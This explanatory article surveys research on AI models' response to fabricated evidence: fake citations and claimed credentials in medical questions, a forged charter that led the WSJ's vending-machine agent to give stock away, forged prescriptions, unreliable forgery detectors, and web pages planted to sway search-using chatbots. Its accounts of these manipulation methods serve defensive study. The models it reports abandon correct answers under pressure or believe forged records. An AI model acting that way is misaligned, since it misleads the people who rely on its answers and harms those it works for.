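An assistant that cannot look anything up has to judge a citation without checking the source. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, respond to false medical claims with and without fabricated sources. The study used 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites. A language model wrote one plausible false claim for each question, and a physician checked them all. The check was necessary because one of the claims, that red meat is a source of iron, was true.

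The user made the false claim either in the first message or in a challenge after the model had answered correctly. The user cited no source, one fabricated journal article, or an expert consensus backed by guidelines from an invented organisation, and claimed to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. The developer's instructions contained the verified answer in some trials but not in others. The researchers ran every combination ten times on each question with each model, 1.2 million trials in total.

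The effect of the fabricated sources depended on when they appeared. When the user made the false claim in the first message, the models adopted it in 1.99% of trials without a source, 2.53% with one fabricated source and 3.08% with several. When the user made it after the model had answered, the models gave in far more often, but sources reduced the rate, from 8.69% without any to 6.63% with one and 5.67% with several. The averages for challenges after an answer hide large differences between the models:

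| Model | No source | One fabricated source | Several fabricated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65% | 0.45% | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 4.54% | 1.57% | 1.96% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.91% | 12.55% | 7.90% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14.76% | 4.56% | 6.60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 16.05% | 14.29% | 12.02% |
| All five | 8.69% | 6.63% | 5.67% |

One fabricated source made Qwen2.5-72B give in much more often. In the trials where the claim came first, only three models accounted for the overall rise, while GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 gave in less than 1% of the time with or without sources. A builder cannot assume that a particular model will match the average.

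Ping and colleagues classified the sentences in about 236,000 reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3, in trials where the model had the verified answer. When a fabricated source was present, the models used 24.1% of their sentences to assess the user and the evidence if the challenge came after an answer, and 18.2% if it came with the question. In one pair of matched trials, Qwen3 identified a citation as implausible after answering and kept its answer. When the same claim and citation came with the question, it accepted them and invented an author and a study method to go with them.

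The researchers suggest that a model given the question and the evidence together has to answer and judge the source in one pass, and may treat the source as support. If the challenge comes after it has answered, it can devote its next turn to judging it. They offer this only as a possible explanation, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The traces also suggest why models gave in more often after answering. In some traces, the model began to doubt its earlier answer. When this doubt took up little of the reasoning, models gave in less than 2% of the time, but when it took up more than 40%, they gave in about 77% of the time. Few traces were above 40%, and a model already about to give in may write more about its own mistakes.

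Part of the drop from 8.69% may also come from the wording of the challenges rather than the sources. The challenge without a source ended by asking whether the model was sure about its previous answer, while the challenges with sources asked it more firmly to reconsider. Asking about the earlier answer invites the kind of self-examination that went with giving in. An experiment that changed only the source would settle whether the wording matters.

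### Claimed professions and the verified answer

The user's claimed profession had a clearer effect. When users challenged an answer the model had already given, those claiming to be physicians had 2.62 times the odds laypeople had of making it give in. The ratio was 2.19 for medical students and 1.23 for nurses. Physicians' challenges succeeded 9.01% of the time, and laypeople's 5.05%. It is surprising that medical students had more success than practising nurses, who know more. The students credited their false claims to their coursework, the nurses to clinical experience and the laypeople to something they had read online, so the models may have been responding to these stated sources as well as to the job titles.

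Giving the model the verified answer raised the share of correct first answers from 83.4% to 96.6%. It also cut the rate of giving in from 3.73% to 1.34% when the false claim came in the first message, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% when the user challenged a correct answer. When the model gave in to such a challenge, it dropped a correct answer that it had already given and that was still in the developer's instructions. The shop's assistant is in the same position when it has been given the 30-day policy.

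How often the models gave in depended more on the question than on the model. They gave in most often on questions about how common diseases are and who is at risk, at 16.6% overall and 13.7% with the verified answer, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% overall in the other categories. Many questions in the worst category have a bare number as their answer, which a model can't work out from its other knowledge. A return period is the same kind of fact, which suggests that a model's own resistance is unreliable on policy questions.

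### Why an older benchmark found the opposite

The earlier benchmark *SycEval* seems to contradict these results. Fanous and colleagues found that challenges with citations produced more changes from right answers to wrong ones than other kinds of challenge, whether they came with the question or after the model's answer. Plain contradictions produced the most changes from wrong to right. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception, with no significant difference between the kinds of challenge.

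The two studies tested different kinds of citation. Ping and colleagues gave the model a journal's name and a year, or mentioned guidelines, with no title, author or findings. In *SycEval*, the challenge with a citation also contained an invented abstract, an argument for the wrong answer and a claim of expertise, because each stronger challenge included the weaker ones. A model can doubt a bare journal name, but the name contains no findings to reason from. An argument and an abstract supply apparent findings, which may persuade a model that can't look up the paper. A claimed profession also raised the rate in the newer study, so some of the effect that *SycEval* attributes to citations may come from the claim of expertise.

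This explanation is reasonable, but it is still a guess because neither study varied the bare name and the abstract separately on the same models. The studies also used different models. *SycEval* tested three proprietary ones that are now old, and it asked about mathematics as well as medicine. Its scoring also differed, which may be why it found more sycophancy when the challenge came with the question, while the newer study found less.

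For someone building an assistant, *SycEval* is the more relevant study, because a customer who wants a refund will paste a whole policy passage rather than just name a document. The drop that Ping and colleagues measured gives no reason to think that an assistant becomes safer when the other party supplies more evidence. Neither study shows how current frontier models handle a full forged document. Shapira and colleagues did test recent frontier models, but with statements endorsing a wrong answer, without a supporting document.

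### How training affects resistance

*Don't Blame The Preferences* traces the weakness through the training of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage. A model learns to predict ordinary text in pre-training, learns from examples of requests and good responses in instruction tuning, and learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better, in preference training. The researchers challenged each copy on 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions, using the four kinds of challenge from *SycEval*. A newer language model wrote the false support.

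Their version of the citation challenge contained an invented paper and a two-sentence abstract, without the claim of expertise. But the published rates average all four kinds of challenge, before and after the model's answer, so they cannot isolate the effect of the invented abstract at any stage. They show how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under the whole mixture:

| Model and subject | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
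|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, mathematics | 65.6% | 37.0% | 30.7% | 25.2% |
| SmolLM3, medicine | 66.1% | 86.0% | 83.5% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 3, mathematics | 76.8% | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| OLMo 3, medicine | 84.1% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3, mathematics | 54.6% | 27.6% | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| Tülu 3, medicine | 61.2% | 79.6% | 69.9% | 71.9% |

All three models resisted better in mathematics after instruction tuning than after pre-training. In medicine, two of them resisted much less well, and OLMo 3 changed little. SmolLM3's gain in mathematics came from an extra stage between the two, after which it gave in 8.2% of the time. Instruction tuning then raised that rate to 37.0%. The subjects probably differ because a model can redo a sum when challenged, but it can only recall a medical fact, with no way to check it. This fits the weakness on questions about how common diseases are.

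In the same experiment, the models barely distinguished true medical claims from false ones. When a model's first answer was wrong, the researchers pushed it towards the correct answer, again with fabricated support. The final models accepted these correct claims 80% to 86% of the time and false claims 72% to 82% of the time. OLMo 3 accepted false claims slightly more often than correct ones. A model that accepts both at about the same rate is not weighing the evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, but a failure to weigh evidence is a much simpler explanation of the flips than careful updating.

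The researchers' main conclusion is that preference training, which earlier work often blamed for sycophancy, plays a secondary part. On all three benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores after instruction tuning were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. All three models are small, and larger models with other training data may behave differently. Some of the instruction-tuning examples also came from frontier models that had gone through preference training, so preference training may have influenced the small models indirectly before they reached that stage.

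### The forged charter and the vending machine

In late 2025, the Wall Street Journal let an AI agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom, as Joanna Stern described in an article that To Vima republished. Anthropic had proposed the experiment, and its partner Andon Labs built the system. Claudius was instructed to make a profit, and it ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the workplace chat. The customers were nearly 70 journalists, who had an incentive to see what they could get out of it.

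The first version of the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A journalist told it that it had broken a company rule by disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The journalist provided no document, but the agent cut every price to zero. Anthropic then moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. For a while the new version refused price cuts and special requests.

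Then the reporter Katherine Long showed Claudius a PDF that described the business as a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also supplied board minutes that named people in the chat as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and temporarily halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it after they discussed it, and everything became free again.

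A search by name in Delaware's register of companies would have shown whether the company in the charter existed. That might not have been enough, since anyone can register a company, and the register would not show whether it owned the vending machine. Even a genuine charter that listed fun in its mission would not have required the agents to give the stock away.

The minutes were a private record, so the agents needed to check them with a known contact. The directors named in them were customers who stood to gain free snacks, so asking them would have confirmed nothing. Andon Labs had set up the machine and knew who was in charge of it. One message to its staff, through a channel the journalists could not write to, would have stopped the forgery. Seymour could not confirm the minutes, because its information about the board came from Claudius, who got it from Long.

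Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that the agent may have lost track of its goals because its context had filled up with instructions and conversation. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that ran the experiment, added that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's ordinary users get. He regarded each failure as something to fix and the experiment overall as progress, since earlier models would have done far worse. A crowded context may well have made the agents easier to push, but even an agent with an empty context would have had no grounds for judging whether the minutes were real until it asked someone outside the chat. The case also has no comparison run, so it can't show how much the documents added to the effect of several dozen journalists' persistence. The first version had given in to one of them without any document.

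## Checking screenshots and images of documents

A screenshot of an email shows the words and layout but leaves out nearly everything that could establish where the email came from. The customer's mail program holds the sender's full address, the mail server's signature and the rest of the exchange, but the assistant sees only what was on the screen. The image file's date shows only when somebody took the screenshot. The screenshot therefore deserves little more weight than the same words pasted into the chat.

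The picture does add the look of the email, such as the shop's logo and typeface, but this is getting easier to copy. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading image generators can increasingly render realistic layouts and text in many languages. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that publicly accessible generators imitate the surface of an identity document but fail to reproduce its structural and forensic details, and suggests that people may overestimate the risk. That finding may not apply to a shop's email, which has no hologram or machine-readable strip for a forger to get wrong.

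Experienced people also learn little from a document's appearance. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, had AI agents put three invented applicants' names, addresses and account numbers into 47 genuine financial documents, without changing the amounts or layouts. Three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's files, not knowing they had been altered. Of their 132 judgements, 14 (10.6%) cited a real trace of the forgery, and all 14 concerned mismatched identifiers, such as two different account numbers on one statement. Reviewers also complained about cropped-looking transactions and uneven backgrounds on seven savings statements, but the originals looked the same.

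The reviewers noticed the mismatch in 9 of the 23 files where it was visible within the file, but in only 5 of the 78 where it could be found only by comparing the file with another. The study is very small and comes from the fraud-detection company Scam.ai. It gave the reviewers no genuine files, so it doesn't measure how often they would have doubted honest applicants.

An assistant should check the text in a screenshot of an email as it would check pasted text, by comparing the order number, date and staff member's name with the shop's records. A mismatch is useful evidence, though an honest customer may have attached the wrong email. A match is weaker evidence because a customer forging an email would know their own order number.

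The assistant can also ask the customer to forward the original email so software can verify the mail server's signature. Suppose 80% of customers with a genuine email can do this, and no forger can produce one that passes. An original that passes has a likelihood ratio of 25, which brings the probability of 90 days to 34%. If the customer sends no original, the screenshot's ratio drops from 5 to about 1.2, so it is very weak evidence.

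### Signed records of an image's origin

Content Credentials, which follow the C2PA standard, are meant to let people check an image's history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes each credential as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, edits and any use of AI, cryptographically tied to the file. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that adds them, and Adobe's programs and some image generators add them too.

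A valid signature does not prove that a document shown in an image is genuine. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), software that follows the standard can detect changes to the credentials and to certain parts of the file, but other parts are exempt. The standard's designers did not intend it to determine authenticity, although some of its advocates have spoken as if they had. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene itself is true. If the customer photographs a forged letter, the credentials will correctly describe the photograph as unedited.

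*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that anyone can also paste the Content Credentials logo onto an image. A logo visible in the picture therefore proves nothing about where the image came from.

Credentials can be more useful when they contradict the customer. If the customer calls a picture a phone screenshot but its signed record lists an image generator as the source, the assistant has a specific reason to doubt the picture.

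Missing credentials mean very little at present. Nobody has to add them, and taking a screenshot, saving the file in another format or uploading it to most sites removes them. Suppose 2% of genuine screenshots arrive with valid credentials and no forgeries do. A screenshot without credentials then has a ratio of 4.9 instead of 5. If 95% of genuine images had them, perhaps because the shop accepted only pictures taken in an app that signs them, missing credentials would lower the ratio to 0.3. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a platform could treat media without credentials as suspicious only if people added credentials to all content, whether or not AI had made it.

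Watermarks, which are signals hidden in the pixels, survive more processing than credentials do and can help software find a record that the file has lost. But a picture has a watermark only if the tool that made it added one, so a missing watermark is equally weak evidence that the picture is genuine.

### What a detector's result is worth

Forgery detectors look for traces of generation or editing in the pixels, so they don't need a signature. Their usefulness depends on the share of forgeries they miss and the share of genuine images they wrongly flag. Suppose a detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine images, and the forgery rate in the coat dispute is 0.08. If the customer's screenshot passes, the assistant multiplies *a* and *m* by 0.95, because 95% of genuine images pass, and *f* by 0.1, because 10% of forgeries do. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.475 / (0.019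 + 0.008), or about 17.6, and the probability of 90 days rises from 9% to 26%. If the detector caught only half of the forgeries, the probability would rise to 14%.

Even a perfect detector could raise the probability only to 34%, the figure for a forgery rate of zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 real detectors on 20,000 images full of text, half of them AI-generated. About four in five of the images were screenshots or other screen images, and the rest showed paper documents. Fourteen of the detectors were specialised, and the other three were general models simply asked to judge each image. None reached 80% accuracy. The table applies some of the measured rates to the coat example, alongside the two imagined detectors.

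| Detector | Forgeries caught | Genuine images flagged | Probability of 90 days after a pass | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, strong | 90% | 5% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Imagined, weak | 50% | 5% | 14% | 1.2% |
| GAPL, the most accurate of the 17 | 76.2% | 17.5% | 19% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 1.2% | 15% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 2.6% | 13% | 0.9% |

A flag from GAPL is a poor reason to reject a screenshot. In 1,000 disputes, GAPL would flag about 60 of the 78 forgeries and about 5 of the 30 genuine emails. A flagged screenshot would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so the customer who supplied it would be slightly more likely to be right than a customer chosen at random. A flag from Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be much stronger evidence against the customer, with a ratio of about 0.15, because that model rarely flagged genuine images.

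A builder cannot expect a published benchmark's rates to hold for the shop's customers. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on photographed documents such as receipts and tickets, with each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine images. The best, DDA, caught 59.4% of the AI-made documents, compared with 72.7% of AI-made pictures of ordinary scenes. In Zhang and colleagues' test, DDA wrongly flagged a similar 6% of genuine images but caught only 11.6% of the fakes. The two tests used different image generators and different kinds of document. The detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) caught 99.9% of fakes on one standard benchmark and 58% on a collection called Deepfake-Eval-2024, with false alarms at 1% in both cases.

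Zhang and colleagues found that compression, noise and the ripple patterns from photographing a screen pushed detectors' accuracy towards chance. Ordinary handling can have this effect, since messaging apps compress the pictures that honest customers send. Fu and colleagues found that the traces of generation in documents tend to be concentrated in small areas, while most detectors examine only the centre of the picture. Running the detector on several areas might catch more forgeries, but the builder would have to measure the false alarm rate again, since each extra area is another chance to flag a genuine image.

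All of these tests used AI-generated images. If a forger changes the text of an email and then takes an ordinary screenshot, the pixels contain no traces of image generation, so a pass from such a detector should leave the ratio at about 5. To get a catch rate it can use, a shop has to test the detector on the kinds of forgery its staff have found.

### A forged prescription against a correct answer

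The signatures and detectors described so far work outside the model. Many assistants have neither, so the model has to judge the image itself. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, using four open vision-language models (models that take both images and text) with at most 8 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma-4B, which Google trained for medicine.

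The study asked models 400 yes/no questions about real X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. If a model answered correctly, a scripted user asserted the opposite for up to ten turns. In half of the conversations, the user also attached an image of a forged prescription with the wrong answer in its diagnosis field. The scan stayed in the conversation, so the model could always look at it again. In one script the user only insisted, in another the user cited a neighbour, a nurse and then the user's doctor, and in a third the user cited radiologists and hospital boards. The study ran every combination with and without a notice in the system prompt that all documents were synthetic, for a total of 19,200 conversations.

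Without the notice, the models abandoned 80.1% of their 6,488 correct answers. That figure combines conversations in which the user attached the prescription, where the rate was 80.7%, and conversations with no attachment, where it was 79.4%. Of the abandoned answers, 99.7% were abandoned within three turns.

The similar averages hide opposite effects in different models. The table shows the flip rates for the two largest models without the notice, comparing the same questions with and without the prescription:

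| Model | Script | Words only | With the forged prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Insisting | 45.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Neighbour to doctor | 74.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Specialists | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Insisting | 60.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Neighbour to doctor | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Specialists | 77.7% | 50.9% |

The prescription made a large difference to Qwen2.5-VL-7B only when the user cited no authority. The changes under the other two scripts could be due to chance. It helped Qwen3-VL-8B keep its answer under all three scripts. MedGemma gave in at least 97% of the time whatever the user did, which left little room for the prescription to raise that rate. Models split in a similar way over fabricated citations in text, but Ping and colleagues' averages did not show it.

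Some of these differences could have been noise, since a model that is unsure of a scan may answer the same question differently each time. To check, the researchers repeated the comparison with only the questions a model had answered correctly in all six identical first calls. The significant effects in both larger models remained. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave a consistent first answer to only about half of the questions, and its one significant effect disappeared.

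Another control used questions that a model had first answered wrongly, so the user was agreeing with its mistake. Qwen3-VL-8B switched to the correct answer in 47% of cases without the prescription and 70% with it. The researchers suggest that the prescription makes this model re-examine the scan. But the model could also be giving the opposite answer to whatever the prescription states. On a yes/no question, that would preserve its correct answers and fix its wrong ones, as Qwen3-VL-8B tended to do. Testing genuine prescriptions with the right diagnosis would distinguish these explanations, but the experiment included none. The results therefore don't show whether Qwen3-VL-8B weighs documents well or would reject genuine ones just as readily.

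### Rejecting the document and adopting its answer

The researchers also recorded whether the model discounted the prescription in its reply, for example by calling it invalid or unable to override the scan. Without the notice, the models discounted the prescription while still holding the correct answer in 915 of the 3,232 conversations that included one. In 362 of those 915 (40%), they later abandoned that answer.

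Nearly all of those conversations came from two models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected the prescription in 385 conversations and later flipped in 77% of them. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected it in 513 and later flipped in 11% of them, always under the script that led from the neighbour to the doctor. In 116 of its flips, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected the prescription and adopted the prescription's answer in the same reply. For example, when shown a CT scan with two kidneys, it said the prescription did not change what the scan showed, but switched to the prescription's answer.

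The format of the replies may explain part of this. The system prompt required the answer first, followed by one sentence of reasoning, so a rejection in the same reply came too late to affect the answer. The format cannot explain the later flips, where the model's earlier rejection was already in its context. In those cases, the model may have deferred to the user, who kept insisting, even though it had dismissed the prescription.

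So an assistant's comments about a document give its builder poor evidence of what it will do. If the shop's assistant says it cannot verify the customer's screenshot but approves the refund anyway, the shop still loses the price of the coat.

Warning the models did not reliably help either. With the notice that documents were synthetic, Qwen3-VL-8B's flip rate fell from 77.8% to 47.3% in conversations that used the specialist script and had no document attached. With the same notice, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's flip rate rose from 89.4% to 99.6% when the user attached the prescription and merely insisted. The models also read in the notice that their answers would not affect anyone's care, so it is impossible to tell which part changed the rates.

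The experiment has other limits. The prescription was a crude template with placeholder names, and a better forgery would probably be harder to reject. The user's messages also mentioned the prescription, so the effect cannot be attributed to the image alone. The researchers identified rejections with keyword rules, which they checked against only a small hand-labelled sample. The system prompt required a yes or no answer and prohibited declining or referring the user to a healthcare provider. An assistant that can ask for the original document might give in less often. All four models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

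### Larger models and reasoning before the answer

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.2, that write out their reasoning before answering questions about images. The user supplied no document and only claimed that a wrong answer was right. Flatly stating the wrong answer was most effective. In single messages, it changed 57.9% of correct answers on average, compared with 45.1% for a claim of authority.

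Under pressure, these models' reasoning and answers nearly always went wrong together. The researchers then took cases in which a model had switched to a wrong answer under every kind of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and had it answer again. This restored 79.2% of the answers to maths problems but only 31.4% of the answers about pathology images. A maths answer follows from the steps before it, whereas a yes/no judgement about a tissue sample involves few steps. The question of the return period in the coat dispute also involves few steps, so having the assistant reason first may not protect it much.

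### Official labels and the position of text

The heading on a document can influence a model even when the developer has told it to ignore the document. In *GradeTrap*, Dessai (2026) showed three smaller commercial models images of a question with a student's answer filled in and a conflicting answer on a card beside it, and varied only the card's heading. The models were told to ignore everything on the page except the question. They chose the conflicting answer 5.4% of the time when the heading was "Alternative answer" and 24.9% of the time when it presented the card as the official answer key. Presenting the card as a teacher's review had a smaller effect, and presenting it as a peer's review had no reliable effect. The official-key heading raised the rate by about 23 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 6 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

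All 60 questions had two defensible answers, so a changed answer was not necessarily an error. A model may also change its answer more easily on such questions than on questions of plain fact. But a shop's letterhead works in much the same way as the official heading, and a customer can add either to an image.

The position of a text mattered more than its label in an experiment on medical models. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, took the reasoning that LLaVA-Med and MedGemma had written about a scan, changed one clinical detail and gave it back to the model. LLaVA-Med adopted the answer implied by the altered text 33.3% of the time when the text was presented as outside evidence, and 73.5% of the time when it was placed where the model's own reasoning goes. For MedGemma the rates were 55.9% and 61.6%. Attributing the text to a senior radiologist instead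 of a medical student made no reliable difference to LLaVA-Med and a difference of under 4 percentage points to MedGemma.

The evidence in that experiment was text, so the result may not apply to images. It is still relevant to assistants whose software transcribes a screenshot before the model answers. If the software puts the transcript among the model's own notes, the model may rely on the customer's words as if they were its own conclusions. It is safer to keep the transcript in the customer's message, labeled as coming from an image the customer supplied.

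## Searching the web when pages may have been planted

The customer in the coat dispute also linked to a web page that lists a 90-day return period. A careful assistant would run its own search instead of relying on that link, but the customer may have planted a page for the search to find.

### From a dispute to a search query

When an assistant has a search tool, the model writes a short query based on the conversation. The search engine returns a list of results, usually with a title, an address and a line or two of text for each. The model opens some of the pages and then either searches again or answers.

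If the customer keeps writing "90-day returns" and the model searches for the shop's name with that phrase, the search engine will favour pages that contain it. Searching for the shop's name and "return period" instead avoids this bias.

How much a planted page can affect a search depends largely on the subject. Thousands of pages agree on Plato's main ideas, so one planted page would make little difference. A search for one shop's rule on coats bought in November may find the shop's own page and little else, and the search engine fills the remaining results with the closest matches. Researchers call a topic with little reliable coverage a data void. The term comes from work on search engines, and *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots that search the web, which have to rely on whatever pages exist.

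The first person to publish has a large advantage in a data void, where nobody else has written about a question. Manipulating a search engine used to take many pages. In the "Google bombing" of the 2000s, pranksters on many sites linked the phrase "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's biography until a search for the phrase brought it up (Fortune, 2024). Google changed its ranking method in 2007 to prevent this. But in a data void, a single page may be enough, and a customer can publish it before starting the dispute. The assistant could not tell from the chat whether the page or the dispute came first.

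### The hot dog championship

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested whether one article published anywhere could change the answers of ChatGPT and of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Lily Ray, who advises companies on search rankings, had told him it could. He found that hard to believe, as he recalled in *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, an episode of the radio programme On Point. He wrote an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota, gave himself first place, and filled the rest of the list with fictional people and colleagues who had agreed to appear.

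Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's products were repeating the ranking as fact. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Google's Gemini copied the text almost word for word, both in its own app and in AI Overviews. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo's writer could not tell whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to find the page, and one test is not enough to settle that.

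Sometimes the assistants said that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a sentence stating that it was not satire, and for a while the assistants presented the ranking as true. That sentence deserved no weight as support for the ranking. Honest authors rarely think to deny that they are joking, while someone who has planted a false page has a strong reason to, so the denial is probably evidence against the ranking (a likelihood ratio below 1).

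By Germain's account, the false answers lasted for weeks. They changed after he contacted Google and the BBC published his report. When Gizmodo checked, Google's overview stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first made up a ranking of well-known reporters. When pressed for real data, it named Germain but described his title as coming from a single misleading or humorous source. In late May, when the presenter of On Point put the question to Google on air, the answer described the claim as a deliberate internet hoax and cited Germain. By then a major news site had published a true account of the hoax, filling the gap in reliable information that the hoax had relied on. The companies may also have corrected this answer by hand.

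The weakness remained when Scientific American interviewed Germain for *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had also published an invented list of traffic police who were good with hula hoops, and Google's overview was still repeating it when the interviewer searched for it. Germain said that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider had tried to copy him by publishing an article giving herself the hot dog title, but the assistant went on naming him. He thinks this was most likely because several pages already repeated his version, including his own BBC report, which had called it false.

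Google and OpenAI told Germain that nobody asks which technology journalist is best at eating hot dogs. The objection is reasonable, since he tested one silly question and his page had no accurate page to compete with. But Germain also found companies doing the same for money. A brand of cannabis gummies had got AI to describe its products as "free from side effects", which is untrue. Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey, and about the best companies for retirement accounts that hold gold, came from press releases by firms that ranked highly in them. He also cited a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, linked in about 44% of cases to a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first.

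In May 2026 Google changed its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reports that Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, as Gizmodo explained at the time. On the day of the change, Germain found somebody else using the same trick. The threat of a lower ranking may deter a clinic that depends on its website, but it will hardly worry a customer who needs a planted page only until a refund arrives.

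### One false article among thousands of true ones

The assistants Germain tested had no true page about the championship to find. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested the opposite situation, in which true pages are plentiful but a false one comes first in the search results. They had GPT-5 generate four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, covering laws, companies and court cases that exist nowhere else. Because they had decided what was true in each world, they knew the right answer to every question. They removed any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587.

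The models had up to 100 rounds to search and read. Each search returned ten results with titles and short extracts, and the models could open any article in full. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false article, written for that question, at the top of the first search's results and changed nothing else. One question asked for the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent review, and called the true figure a widespread error left over from a draft.

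Each model answered every question ten times in each condition, for a total of 70,440 runs. Claude Opus 4.1 graded the answers. The last column of the table shows the drop as a share of each model's original score.

| Who answered | Correct without the false article | Correct with it | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
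| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | too few to tell |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | none to lose |
| People (50 questions) | 98% | 93% | 5% |

The two smallest models could hardly answer anything in either condition, so their results reveal nothing about planted pages.

The models did not search much more when the sources conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. In a run that Shah and Ozgur describe as representative, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article, stopped and answered $8.7 million with a stated confidence of 90%. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure, so more searching alone would not have been enough.

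The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so a shop can't rely on its assistant to report low confidence whenever a planted page has misled it. Accuracy fell even though the instructions had warned the models that articles might contain fabrications and told them to be sceptical and to compare sources where possible. Most developers would probably try a general warning like that first.

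The human result shows that the questions could be answered with the same search tool, and Shah and Ozgur claim no more than that. As a comparison, it is too generous to the human participants, because each question came up in both conditions and a person who had already answered it without the false article may have remembered the answer. The 93% is also odd, because no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives that figure, and Shah and Ozgur do not explain how they calculated it.

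All six models come from OpenAI and date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may compare sources better, but Germain's 2026 test doesn't show whether they do, because it did not ask the same question with and without the false page. Shah and Ozgur tested the false article only in first place. They suspect that models give the top result too much weight, but without runs in which the article came third or eighth, the effect of its position can't be separated from the effect of its content. They call their result a lower bound on the weakness, but for a single false page it looks more like the worst case, since first place is presumably the most damaging.

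In these worlds several articles supported each true claim, while the false claim usually appeared in only one. An assistant could therefore do well on the benchmark by rejecting everything it found on a single site. In a shop, the same rule would make it turn away a customer whose true claim appears on only one page, which is normal for a small shop's seasonal offer.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites run from Moscow that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts it at 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported an audit by their company, NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation. Ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in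 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder, the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of answers and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%.

NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately feeding chatbots. Other researchers had already called this practice "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with a claim so that language models absorb it in training or find it when they search. Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, more cautiously described this as the network's potential intent. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's addresses cited by chatbots, in Wikipedia articles and in notes that X users attach to posts.

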